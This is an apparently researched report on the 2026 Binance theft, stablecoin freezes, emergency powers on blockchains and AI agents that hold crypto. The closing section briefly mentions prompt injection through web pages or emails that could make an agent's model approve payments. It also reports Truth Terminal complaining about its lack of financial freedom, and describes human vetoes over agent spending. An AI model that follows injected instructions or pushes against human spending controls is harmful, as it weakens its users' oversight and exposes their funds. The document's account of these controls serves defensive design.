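*How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the break-in. On 20 October the thieves used an employee's hacked computer and the company's internal AI tool to get to two engineers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they reached the system that signs payments. Binance's investigation doesn't establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself.

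Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the thieves' transfers carried valid signatures, so the blockchains processed them like any other payment. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) cites TRM Labs' finding that the money left Binance over ten blockchains, most of it within about 20 minutes. Both tracing firms blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, but North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement.

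The times below come from Chowdhary and from TRM's count, which Novaknown reports. They are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

| Time | Event | Minutes after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | The main transfers out of Binance begin | −33 |
| 20:24 | The thieves make their largest sweep | −14 |
| 20:38 | A security researcher, Taylor Monahan, warns Tether | 0 |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT | 23 |
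| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC | 26 |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a possible security problem | 37 |
| 21:25 | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion | 47 |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD | 83 |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 | 92 |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's council takes 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | 210 |

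Chainalysis puts the start of the theft at about 20:20 and says the freezes had started by 21:14. TRM's earlier time for the first freeze is more likely to be right. Chowdhary also says the issuers acted less than 30 minutes after the alarm, which means before 21:08, and Circle's chief executive announced at 21:18 that it had already frozen more than $800 million. Chainalysis may have been describing a later freeze of wallets to which the thieves had just moved another $175 million. Tether's statement that it froze over $1.5 billion in 30 minutes fits TRM's times if the half hour started with its first freeze.

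It is less clear who persuaded the issuers to act. Weeks and Kharif credit requests from Binance and the US government, whereas Chowdhary's account starts with Monahan, a member of the security research group SEAL. Both accounts can be true if Binance contacted the issuers privately. It said nothing publicly until after the first freezes.

Some of the other measures were less precise. Aave froze the markets in which the thieves had borrowed about 19,760 ether, but couldn't recover the ether it had already lent. World Liberty froze the USD1 still in Binance's compromised wallet, presumably to keep the thieves from taking it. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals, so customers trading with borrowed money couldn't add collateral and lost their positions. Binance promised to repay them.

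### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the theft vary mainly because prices moved. TRM valued the assets at $6.36 billion when they left Binance and at $6.23 billion when it reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Binance settled on $6.34 billion. The tracing firm Elliptic put the theft at $6.43 billion and said 44% of it was frozen, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

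The figures for frozen money differ more. Binance's highest figure combines freezes by several partners at one point in time (EconoTimes, *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack*, 2026). The latest figure comes from US authorities (Sinkewicz, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, 2026).

| Source of the count | Time or date | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|
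| Binance | 29 October, 23:35 UTC | $2.54 billion |
| TRM Labs | 30 October, 00:30 UTC | $2.7 billion |
| Chainalysis | 30 October | about $2.8 billion |
| Binance | 30 October, 19:33 UTC | about $3 billion |
| Binance | 3 November | $2.85 billion |
| Elliptic | 5 November | about $2.83 billion |
| US authorities | 12 November | more than $2.7 billion |

Circle probably accounts for most of the rise on 30 October. TRM's count of $2.7 billion included about $1.77 billion from Tether but only $825 million from Circle, whose total later reached $1.1 billion. Adding the difference brings the count to $2.97 billion, close to Binance's $3 billion. The later drop to $2.85 billion is harder to explain. Binance may have counted some money twice at first, or included tokens that never left its own wallets. Falling prices can't be the reason, because nearly all of the frozen assets were dollar tokens.

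Depending on which figures one combines, the companies and the council stopped between 40% and 48% of the stolen money. TRM's numbers give 42%.

### Which assets got away

TRM's count divides the haul by where it was four and a half hours after the theft began:

| Assets | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, or taken by Arbitrum's council | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Ether and bitcoin still with the thieves | $2.4 billion | 38% |
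| Everything else | $1.26 billion | 20% |

The last group included 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, and 970,500 SOL, worth roughly $90 million. XRP is the native coin of a blockchain that Ripple helped create. Ripple could freeze its much newer and smaller dollar token, but not XRP.

The 42% figure understates how well the issuers did with the tokens they controlled. They froze about $2.66 billion in stablecoins that night. They missed about $325 million in stablecoins and another 48 million RLUSD that the thieves had already sold, and about 360 million USDT that had left the wallets before Tether froze them. By this rough count, the issuers froze 78% of the stablecoins, though the true share could be somewhat lower because some of the other unfrozen tokens may also have been stablecoins.

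Arbitrum's council recovered 8,426 ether, about 2% of what the thieves had held. The thieves still had more than 420,000 ether, which the council couldn't reach because it wasn't on Arbitrum.

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) warned that they had already spread the money over thousands of addresses. Companies froze about $43 million, or 3%, in the first weeks. By 20 March the thieves had exchanged 86% of the ether for bitcoin, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, and investigators later lost track of more than $1 billion.

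Novaknown concludes that the mix of assets made the difference and the response did not. The claim about assets is convincing. The council's $20 million was less than 1% of the ether and bitcoin taken from Binance, which is no better than Bybit's 3%, although the Bybit figure covers weeks instead of hours. But the response mattered for the stablecoins. Under its earlier policy, Circle would have waited for a court order. If the thieves had sold all their USDC in the meantime, the frozen share in TRM's count would have been 29% instead of 42%.

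### The price of leaving stablecoins

The thieves expected a freeze and took a 12% loss to get out of stablecoins before it came. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million. Novaknown's figures are consistent with this. The thieves received about 122,300 ether, so they paid about $2,660 for each when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350.

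Bitquery, a blockchain data company, estimates their loss from bad prices at $119 million, probably because it counts more of their trades. Block builders and validators collected $29.5 million of that. Some of the operators who could have delayed the trades therefore made money from them, although they may not have known who was trading.

Selling at a 12% loss makes financial sense if the chance of losing the tokens to a freeze is more than 12%, and for the thieves it was close to 100%. They lost so much because they were selling a huge amount in a hurry. An entity with a small treasury and no deadline would normally get a much better price and face a much lower risk of a freeze, so 12% is a poor guide to its costs.

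The issuers also had time to act because the thieves sold slowly, at about $16 million a minute. At that rate, selling the $1.8 billion that Tether and Circle froze in their first two actions would have taken nearly two hours, probably at worsening prices. An issuer could take an hour and still freeze most of a haul this size, whereas the thieves could have sold $10 million in under a minute.

The price of ether then fell. The ether bought for $325 million in stablecoins would be worth about $195 million at $1,596 per ether, the price displayed with CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). The frozen stablecoins kept their value, but nobody could spend them.

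### The assets since October

On 7 November, Elliptic found that the thieves had turned about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). The bitcoin they had stolen directly hadn't moved yet, and neither had most of the ether.

By 20 November the thieves were moving much more. CoinLab reports that they had mixed at least 2,310 bitcoin, then worth $149 million, with other people's coins to hide the trail, and had moved out 488,000 ether. The mixed bitcoin may be the same coins as the 2,300 from two weeks earlier, since the amounts are so close. If so, the 18,270 bitcoin that the thieves held on the first night had still not gone through a mixer.

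Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that wallets linked to the theft still held $2.35 billion on 22 November. This total probably includes XRP, SOL and other coins as well as ether and bitcoin, because the ether and bitcoin from the first night were worth $2.4 billion at the time and prices had since dropped sharply.

Binance hasn't confirmed how much of the frozen money it has received. Customers didn't have to wait for it because Binance covered the loss itself. It had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that customers still withdrew $3.6 billion more than they deposited once withdrawals resumed.

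### Comparison with earlier incidents

Elem and Talmon, whose study appeared eight months before the theft, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have applied in 601 of them, with losses of $9.6 billion. Such a power was used in 130, and they could verify the timing and outcome in 52 of those cases.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
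|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Committees | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" seems to mean the share of the threatened money that an intervention saved. The five votes scored 100%, 73%, 100%, 66% and 100%, an average of 87.8%. Key holders, who scored 38%, may therefore have saved part of the money in many cases rather than failing completely in 62% of them.

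Elem and Talmon count response time from the first credible alert. By that measure, Tether took 23 minutes, slightly less than the typical key holder, and Arbitrum's council took three and a half hours, much longer than the typical committee. The measure excludes the time before anyone notices a theft, which was six days when hackers took $625 million from Ronin in March 2022.

The success rate of the response to the Binance theft depends on which funds are counted. The response as a whole froze 42% of the stolen funds, close to the average for key holders. Issuers froze 78% of the stolen stablecoins. Arbitrum's council froze everything it targeted, but that was only 0.5% of the theft.

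A quick freeze can also fail. In November 2025, the team behind the Sonic blockchain froze a thief's account within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5% of the money because the freeze didn't block every way of moving it.

### Putting the theft into the cost formula

The central term of Elem and Talmon's cost formula, given in the first section, multiplies the time a power takes by the damage per minute. If the damage is the stablecoins thieves sell before a freeze, the rate in the Binance theft was about $16 million a minute. At that rate, a power that takes 30 minutes would cost about $490 million, and one that takes 75 minutes about $1.2 billion.

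For a week-long vote, the same multiplication gives $164 billion, or 26 times what the thieves stole, so the formula needs a cap at the amount still at risk. It also cannot account for the ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could have frozen, however quickly it acted.

For the cost of merely having the power, Elem and Talmon use

CentralizationCost(m) = MarketCap × DiscountRate(m) × (1 − s)

where s is the average tone of online comments, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. Take a network worth $1 billion and a discount rate of 5%. Comments about recovering stolen money averaged +0.236 in their sample, which gives a cost of $38 million. General comments about hacks averaged −0.267, which gives $63 million.

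Elem and Talmon say the comments support their prediction that public approval lowers this cost. But they had already built that assumption into their formula, and the comments don't show that any network lost value because it had an emergency power. People also write angrily about hacks for reasons unrelated to freezing. Elem and Talmon describe these costs as aids to thinking that nobody can measure with much confidence.

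### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Most of the votes in the table came after somebody or something had already stopped the money, as on Sui and Gnosis Chain, so the table doesn't show that votes work best. In one of the five cases, which involved no theft, the lending protocol MakerDAO voted to change its settings in March 2023, when USDC briefly fell below one dollar.

Committees' lead over key holders is also fragile, because there are only nine committee cases. If one went from complete success to complete failure, the committee average would fall by 11 percentage points, and two such changes would more than erase the 16-point lead. Some cases are hard to classify. After a reviewer questioned the figure for votes, Elem and Talmon moved two cases to other groups.

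The 52 cases aren't a random sample either. They exclude the 471 eligible incidents in which nobody intervened, and they come from incidents with good records. Teams may be more willing to publish a detailed account when they have saved the money. Key holders also tend to respond first, while the theft is still under way, whereas committees and voters may deal with what is left.

Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses in the eligible cases. Elem and Talmon conclude that losses follow a power law, a pattern in which very large cases dominate, although the very low p-value they report would normally count against that exact fit. Even if the fit isn't exact, one new case can change the totals substantially. The 52 interventions together protected about $1.6 billion over ten years, while Tether and Circle froze about $2.6 billion in one night.

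### An obvious theft from a well-known victim

Conditions for a freeze were unusually good. Tether and Circle already knew Binance, and nobody doubted that the money belonged to it or its customers. Billions of dollars leaving an exchange within minutes are easy to notice on a public ledger. Binance set up a response team that grew to about 100 people, and the FBI and the US Secret Service joined the investigation. Weeks and Kharif write that Tether and Circle reacted unusually quickly.

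A small organisation can't count on any of this. If thieves took $50,000 from a DAO at the weekend, its members might not notice until Monday, and they would have to convince Tether that the money was theirs. Even Conduit, which had a company and lawyers, spent more than a year waiting for the return of its own USDT before it sued.

The theft is even less informative about freezing an entity that spends its own money. Such an entity makes payments with its own key, probably in ordinary amounts, so no victim would raise the alarm and no researcher would spot a sudden outflow. The issuer would need another reason to act, such as a sanctions listing or a court order, and somebody would first have to identify the entity's addresses. Tether's 23 minutes does not include the time these steps would take.

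## Whether an on-chain entity can run without these intermediaries

An on-chain entity can replace most of these companies and committees. Some substitutes are cheap, but nearly all of them make the entity depend on something else.

| Service | Substitute | Cost | What the entity still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Ether or bitcoin | Swings in price | Validators or miners |
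| Stablecoin issuer | A stablecoin backed only by ether | A small market | A price oracle |
| Sequencer and security council | Ethereum itself | Higher fees, slower payments | Validators |
| Validators | None, only a choice of chain | – | Most of that chain's operators |
| Website and domain | Copies on other hosts, or direct calls to the contract | Lost customers | Whoever hosts the copies |
| Hosted node | A private node | About $35 a month, plus maintenance | Electricity, internet and software updates |
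| Price oracle | Prices from on-chain trades | Manipulation or delay | Traders, and often a stablecoin issuer |
| Lending administrators | Contracts that nobody can change | Bugs that nobody can repair | A price oracle |
| Exchange | Swaps on the blockchain | No ordinary money at the end | Traders, and sometimes the operators of the swap service |
| Supplier | Another seller who accepts ether | Less choice | Somebody who will buy the ether for dollars |

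An on-chain entity can replace its technical intermediaries much more easily than its money. A program can call contracts directly from its own node and use forced inclusion to get payments past a sequencer that blocks them, though it has to leave the layer-2 network to escape the security council's control.

### Living on ether alone

Ether fell 29% in three weeks, from $2,314 on 4 November 2026 to $1,642 on 25 November, according to the prices displayed with Basis Desk's *THORChain Restarts Swaps Amid North Korea Laundering Scrutiny* (2026) and Tomlin's *The history and slow death of Dai* (2026). Bitcoin fell 25% over the same period, so splitting the treasury between the two would hardly have helped.

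Suppose the DAO from the earlier examples has 10 ether and bills of $1,000 a month. Its ether would cover 23 months of bills at the 4 November price, but only 16 at the 25 November price. To be sure of covering a full year after a fall of that size, it would have to start with about $16,900 in ether instead of $12,000. The extra $4,900 is roughly this DAO's cost of doing without a stablecoin, and a deeper fall would raise it. Ether can also rise, but the DAO can't use a later gain to pay bills that are due now.

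### Liquity's stablecoins

Liquity is a set of lending contracts on Ethereum that create a dollar token against deposits of ether. The original version, whose token is called LUSD, has run since 2021. Portals' *What Is Liquity V2?* describes this version as having no admin keys, no governance and no way to upgrade the contracts. LUSD has no blacklist, and nobody can add one.

A borrower has to deposit ether worth at least 110% of the LUSD they take out. Two kinds of trade then keep LUSD near a dollar:

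- If LUSD falls to $0.97, a trader can buy 1,000 for $970 and exchange them with the contract for $1,000 of ether. After a fee of, say, 1%, the trader makes $20, and the contract destroys the LUSD, which reduces the supply.
- If LUSD rises above $1.10, anyone can deposit $110 of ether, borrow 100 LUSD, sell them for more than $110 and never come back for the deposit.

The fee for these exchanges, known as redemptions, depends on how many people are making them. IQ.wiki gives the formula for the part that varies:

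new rate = old rate + 0.5 × (LUSD redeemed / total LUSD)

Redeeming 2% of all LUSD raises the redemption fee by one percentage point. When many holders redeem at once, the higher fee lowers the price floor to a little below a dollar, which slows redemptions. The upper limit on the price is much looser than the floor, and LUSD spent much of its first two years a cent or more above a dollar. A buyer who pays $1.03 and later gets back $1.00 loses about 3%, far less than ether can lose in a bad week.

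The newer version, Liquity V2, lets people borrow a token called BOLD against ether or two tokens that represent staked ether. Borrowers choose their own interest rate, and redemptions take collateral first from those with the lowest rates, so a lower rate saves interest but raises the risk of redemption. They can borrow up to 90.91% of the value of an ether deposit, with a minimum loan of 2,000 BOLD. If the DAO deposited 10 ether at $1,700 and borrowed 8,000 BOLD at 5%, it would owe about $400 a year in interest and face liquidation if ether fell below $880. It could also buy BOLD instead of borrowing it.

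Liquity's claim to need no operator is mostly true. Token holders vote only on where to send a quarter of the revenue. Liquity AG, the company behind the protocol, doesn't run a website for V2. Other people run several, and users can run a copy on their own computers.

However, the contracts rely on Chainlink for the price of ether. If the feed fails, the market that uses it shuts down permanently. Borrowers can still close their loans and take back their deposits, and holders of BOLD can exchange it for collateral at a 2% bonus, but nobody can open a new loan in that market. Although nobody can change the contracts, they depend on a few signers who can change the feed's settings. Those signers could hardly use that power against Liquity alone. Unlike LUSD, BOLD is also exposed to the other organisations that govern the staked-ether tokens behind part of it.

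Liquity V2's launch showed the other drawback of contracts that nobody can change. It opened on 23 January 2025 and issued 33 million BOLD within two weeks, according to Delphi Digital's *Liquity v2 Update*. On 12 February Liquity disclosed a problem. Because it couldn't repair the contracts, it had to release new ones, and users had to move their own money. An entity that nobody was looking after could have missed the announcement. ChainSecurity's *Liquity Bold Audit* rated the security of the core contracts as good but warned that such complex code carries more risk than simpler code.

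### Why DAI and USDS still depend on Circle

DAI is older and far better known than LUSD, and people often describe it as decentralised. MakerDAO, which created DAI, has since renamed itself Sky and introduced a successor called USDS. Holders can convert DAI into USDS one for one, and the same reserves back both.

Circle can't freeze DAI in somebody's wallet, because the DAI contract has no blacklist, but it can freeze some of the reserves that back DAI. S&P Global Ratings lists three main kinds of reserve: crypto such as ether, real-world assets such as US government bonds, and other stablecoins, which essentially means USDC. The USDC sits in a contract called the Peg Stability Module, where anyone can swap one USDC for one USDS or the reverse. This keeps the price closer to a dollar than Liquity's method does, but it also means Circle could block the module's address, which would stop the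 swaps and lock up the USDC in it.

Circle seems unlikely to do that, because it would hurt a great many innocent holders. But a problem with USDC has already affected DAI. In March 2023 Circle confirmed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed. USDC fell 13% below a dollar, and S&P Global Ratings reports that DAI lost its peg too. A bank failure unrelated to ether therefore affected people who had chosen DAI to avoid companies and banks.

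On 19 November 2026, holders exchanged more than $2 billion of USDS for USDC through the module after an analytics report traced $518 million in swaps linked to illicit wallets through it. Block Analitica, which advises Sky on risk, disputed the claims about illicit money. Basis Desk's *Sky Protocol Processes $2B Day as Risk Audit Defends PSM* (2026) reports that the module kept to its one-for-one rate and had over $1 billion of USDC left. The tracing firm Crystal Intelligence had earlier counted $4.8 billion. The peg held because Sky had so much USDC, and the worried holders moved into that same token, which Circle can freeze.

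Sky is also moving away from DAI's original design. Tomlin reports that it has disabled new borrowing in the old vaults, the contracts through which people created DAI against crypto deposits. Unlike DAI's contract, the USDS contract also allows upgrades, so a vote could give it a blacklist.

### How small the alternatives are

| Stablecoin | Amount in circulation | Who could freeze the token or its reserves |
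|---|---|---|
| USDT and USDC | 86% of all stablecoins | Tether and Circle |
| USDS | About $3.1 billion after 19 November 2026 | Circle, for the USDC in reserve |
| BOLD | About $46 million in mid-2026 | Nobody directly |

The 86% comes from Weeks and Kharif. The USDS figure is an estimate based on Basis Desk's *Sky USDS Supply Plunges $2B Amid Illicit Flow Report* (2026), which reports a fall of $2.07 billion, or roughly 40%. That implies a supply of about $5.2 billion before the run. DIA, a data provider, gives a supply of 6.84 billion on Ethereum at the start of October, so either USDS had already shrunk before the run or DIA and Basis Desk count it differently. The BOLD figure is from IQ.wiki, which is not a strong source, but the figure would have to be wrong by a factor of dozens to change the conclusion.

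The other 14% also includes stablecoins with issuers, such as Ripple's RLUSD and World Liberty's USD1, both of which had tokens frozen during the Binance theft. Stablecoins backed only by native assets are such a small part of the market that their size would affect even a modest treasury. A DAO that sold $1 million of BOLD would be selling more than 2% of the total supply.

### Prices without an oracle

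A contract that takes its price from on-chain trades usually reads it from an exchange contract. In the simplest kind, people trade against a pool of two tokens. If the pool holds x ether and y dollars' worth of a stablecoin, the contract sets prices so that each trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged, ignoring fees:

x × y = k

price of ether = y / x

A pool with 1,000 ether and $2 million of stablecoins prices ether at $2,000. To multiply that price by f, a buyer has to pay in y × (√f − 1), where y is the pool's stablecoin balance, so doubling it takes about $828,000. If the buyer can sell the ether back before anybody else trades, they recover nearly all the money. Until they sell, a lending contract that takes its price from the pool would value ether at $4,000 and lend twice as much against it as it should.

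The usual defence is to average the price over time. Suppose the contract uses a simple average over 30 minutes, which is 150 Ethereum blocks. To raise the average by 10% with one distorted block, the manipulator would have to push the price to 16 times its normal level. That would take $6 million and buy 750 ether worth only $1.5 million. Other traders would sell ether into the pool at the inflated price, so the manipulator would lose most of the $4.5 million difference by the next block.

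But an average lags behind the market price. If ether suddenly drops from $2,000 to $1,600, the 30-minute average is still $1,800 15 minutes later, so people can borrow too much against their ether. A contract's designers have to choose between a price that is easy to manipulate and one that is out of date.

Both problems are worst for tokens that few people trade. Before the theft from Drift in April 2026, the attackers created a token, gave it a little liquidity and traded it with themselves to raise its price. TRM Labs reports that Drift's oracles then treated it as legitimate collateral. The attackers had also tricked Drift's signers into approving transactions in advance, so the false price was only part of the $285 million theft. Outside oracles don't solve this problem either if the only market they can take prices from is fake.

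A pool also prices ether in a stablecoin, usually one that an issuer controls, rather than in dollars. With USDC at 87 cents, as in March 2023, a pool would price $2,000 of ether at about 2,300 USDC. A contract that used such a pool to avoid Chainlink would have relied on Circle's bank instead. BOLD or LUSD could replace USDC, but their pools are small and cheaper to manipulate.

### Whether THORChain can freeze funds

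THORChain, the swapping network, doesn't require users to identify themselves. A user can send ether to one vault and receive bitcoin from another. Node operators hold the vaults' keys jointly, so no single operator can spend the coins. There were 93 active nodes in mid-2026. For an entity that can't open an exchange account, a service like this would be an obvious substitute for part of what an exchange does.

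The people who build THORChain say it is neutral infrastructure that doesn't censor. After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, critics wanted it to reject the stolen ether or stop. In *THORSday Community Space* (Raynalytics, 2026), Chad Barraford, one of its main developers, replied that a pause isn't a real option because stolen coins don't go away, so a network that stopped for them could never restart. He and a colleague added that address filters don't catch much. SwapKit, a service that sends customers to THORChain and filters them carefully, still missed the largest tainted swap.

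TRM Labs disputes the claim that nobody can reject transactions on THORChain or shut the network down, citing statements by project members. The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?* says that THORChain could have stopped the money stolen from Bybit, 72% of which went through it. The researcher Taylor Monahan complained in 2025 that THORChain had frozen only legitimate users' funds.

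THORChain has stopped at least part of its service several times:

| Date | What stopped | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Trading | An administrator's key, since abolished |
| January 2025 | Withdrawals from savings and lending | A $200 million insolvency, with almost $100 million of savings locked in |
| February 2025 | Swaps from ether to bitcoin, briefly | Three nodes voted to stop the Bybit money, and four reversed the vote |
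| May–June 2026 | Trading and payments from the vaults | A theft of about $7.4 million from one vault |
| 31 October 2026 | Swaps | Most resumed on 3 November |

According to THORChain's *Emergency Procedures* manual, any one node can pause the entire network for 720 blocks, a little over an hour at six seconds a block. Other nodes can lengthen or shorten the pause. The manual encourages operators to pause the network when in doubt. THORChain's *Network Halts* lists further switches that can stop payments, trading or a whole connected blockchain, but none that can block an individual address.

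THORChain's operators can stop funds from moving, but their standard controls stop everyone's funds, so they can't single out a thief as Tether can. They could probably add that power, since they already install new software by vote. After the vault theft, THORChain developers proposed a release with a setting that quarantines one compromised vault. Banning the suspected attacker's node required votes from 63 of the 93 nodes.

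Barraford's argument about pauses is better than his critics allow, but it doesn't cover what happened in 2025. Pausing for a bug does differ from pausing for a theft, because a bug can be fixed but stolen ether stays stolen. Still, the Bybit thieves needed only about ten days to convert nearly 500,000 ether, and in 2026 THORChain kept trading closed from May until at least 9 June to deal with its own loss. It could therefore have paused for ten days in 2025, which would have given investigators time but locked out every honest user. THORChain also earned $5.5 million from the Bybit money, which gave the operators a reason to reverse the vote, though it doesn't prove they did so for profit.

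THORChain also still depends on stablecoin issuers. In April, Barraford said that if Circle froze THORChain's USDC vaults, payments in USDC would stop, the network would wind up the USDC pool, and the people who had funded it would lose their money. He thought such a freeze was unlikely. THORChain's vaults were frozen that October.

### Surviving and doing business

Staying on a blockchain costs almost nothing. There is no rent for a contract, and it stays there as long as validators keep the chain running. At the fees of late November 2026, a plain transfer of ether cost less than a cent. An entity that also runs its own software and node might need only $50 a month. At that rate, 10 ether at $1,642 each would last about 27 years, assuming the price held and someone accepted ether as payment for the electricity. Tornado Cash's pools and the first version of Liquity are still there years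 after their developers gave up control.

Doing business without these intermediaries is harder, because it depends on what other people hold and accept. An entity that takes payment only in BOLD turns away customers who have USDC and don't want to swap it first. THORChain has faced this problem. Swaps between stablecoins make up roughly 10% of its volume, compared with 80% at some competitors, and Raynalytics reports that THORChain's developers were cutting fees to win some of that trade.

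An entity also can't choose which currency its suppliers accept. If a hosting company accepts only USDC, the DAO has to convert its BOLD to USDC to pay, which exposes it to Circle's blacklist again. Keeping savings in ether protects them, but the same parties still have to agree to each purchase.

How much an on-chain entity needs these intermediaries depends on what it does. One that sells data to other programs for ether, and rents its servers from a host that accepts ether, could run for years without an issuer or an exchange, though it would probably stay small. One with employees, an office or customers who pay by card needs these intermediaries every month. If they refused to serve it, its business would end even though its contracts still worked.

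## AI agents that hold crypto: who has the keys and runs the servers

A program that follows fixed rules can stay on a blockchain for about $50 a month. An AI agent, software in which a language model chooses the next step, needs more than that, because somebody has to run the model as well as look after the key. An AI-controlled treasury is money that an AI decides how to spend without a human approving each payment. Many agents that supposedly own crypto don't have one, because a person still signs for them.

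| Who has the key | Who can stop a payment | What then happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | The person can spend it |
| A wallet company | The company, or the user who sets the limits | It waits until the company signs again |
| Several signers | Enough signers to leave the others short | It waits until they agree |
| Secure hardware that nobody can read | Whoever can switch off the machine | It may be stuck for good |

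In all four cases, an issuer can still freeze its own tokens at the agent's address.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known rich AI agent, never controlled its own wallet. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built it on Llama 70B, a model that anyone can download, and gave it limited freedom to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In October 2024, Truth Terminal's posts inspired a memecoin called GOAT. The agent promoted the coin, and its holding rose above $1 million, as Marino and Juels recount.

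Truth Terminal could move the price of its coins by posting about them, but it couldn't spend them because Ayrey managed the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reports that the bot had complained about its lack of financial freedom, and that Armstrong offered to set up a wallet for it. Ayrey sold the agent's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer held it "responsibly" (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*).

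### Coinbase's three products for agents

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets let an agent spend money without seeing the private key. The key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure, and the agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email, according to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*. The user can cap each payment and the total for a session. Coinbase checks every transfer against the OFAC list and blocks any match before it reaches the blockchain. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* adds that the software also blocks transactions it rates as high-risk.

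The agent can request a payment, but only Coinbase's system can sign it, so even a payment in ether fails if that system doesn't sign. The documentation calls this a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", which overstates the agent's control.

Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, works more like an exchange account. The user connects an existing Coinbase account and sets spending limits, and the agent then trades and makes payments through an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). Users can also confine the agent to a separate sub-account. Coinbase's user agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, lets the company suspend or close an account and take whatever action it considers appropriate to comply with a request from the authorities.

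Base MCP, which Coinbase launched in May 2026, leaves the key with the user. It lets an agent act through the user's Base Account, a smart-contract wallet (Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026)). Under Coinbase's *Base Account and Base App Terms of Service* (2025), the company may suspend access to its services for any reason, but the user owns the assets and is responsible for the keys. A suspended user could in principle reach the same wallet through other software. People who log in with a passkey, a credential stored on a phone or computer, should set up a separate recovery key before any suspension, because a passkey works only with the website it was created for.

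The same terms require users to be at least 18 and make them responsible for everything that happens in the account, so the formal customer is always a person, even if an agent makes all the payments.

CoinMarketCap's *Coinbase Lets AI Agents Trade and Pay for Users* mentions several Coinbase competitors, including Gemini, OKX, MetaMask and MoonPay. Trust Wallet's kit, released in March 2026, lets agents transact on more than 25 blockchains within rules the user sets, according to the OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026).

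### Splitting the key

A shared key lets software make small payments while a person keeps a veto over large ones. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, propose dividing a key into pieces. Some go to software, one goes to a person, and the rest are backups in secure storage. The number of pieces needed for a signature is

pieces needed = software's pieces + 1

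Suppose a key is split into five pieces. The software has two, the person has one and two are backups. A signature takes three pieces, so the software can't sign alone, but it could sign with one of the backups. Airre and Lijour conclude that the person's piece is mandatory for risky actions, such as changing the key or topping up the agent's allowance, but the person has that veto only if the software can't get at the backups.

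The agent makes routine payments from an allowance it can spend without approval. If the allowance is $500 and only a person can refill it, the agent can waste at most $500 before someone has to check on it. Airre and Lijour would also count earlier payments towards each limit. A per-session cap alone protects less, because an agent limited to $50 per session could spend $500 over ten sessions.

In this design, the language model only proposes payments. A fixed program checks each proposal against an invoice or a subscription before creating the transaction. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, but the check should stop a payment to a stranger even if the model follows those instructions.

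### tee_hee and the sealed key

The people who built tee_hee, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum address, tried to lock themselves out of both. They came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots. They ran the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter while the program is running. The setup went as follows:

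1. The program generated an Ethereum private key inside the protected hardware and never sent it out.
2. It took over an email account that had no recovery options and changed the password.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and removed any phone number, connected apps and other sessions.
4. The hardware produced a certificate, backed by Intel's signature, that contained a fingerprint of the software and the name of the X account.

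Anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code to check that the builders didn't have the password.

The lockout from the X account was temporary, because the program released the account's credentials to the administrator after seven days. Nous Research doesn't describe a similar release for the Ethereum key. But the operators acknowledge that they could have unplugged the agent's only machine at any time. They still couldn't have spent the agent's ether, and neither could anyone else, unless another machine could decrypt a copy of the key.

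The language model ran outside the protected hardware. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and the builders say they trusted OpenRouter to run the models faithfully. OpenRouter had no key, but it could have replaced the model's answers with its own, and the agent would have acted on them.

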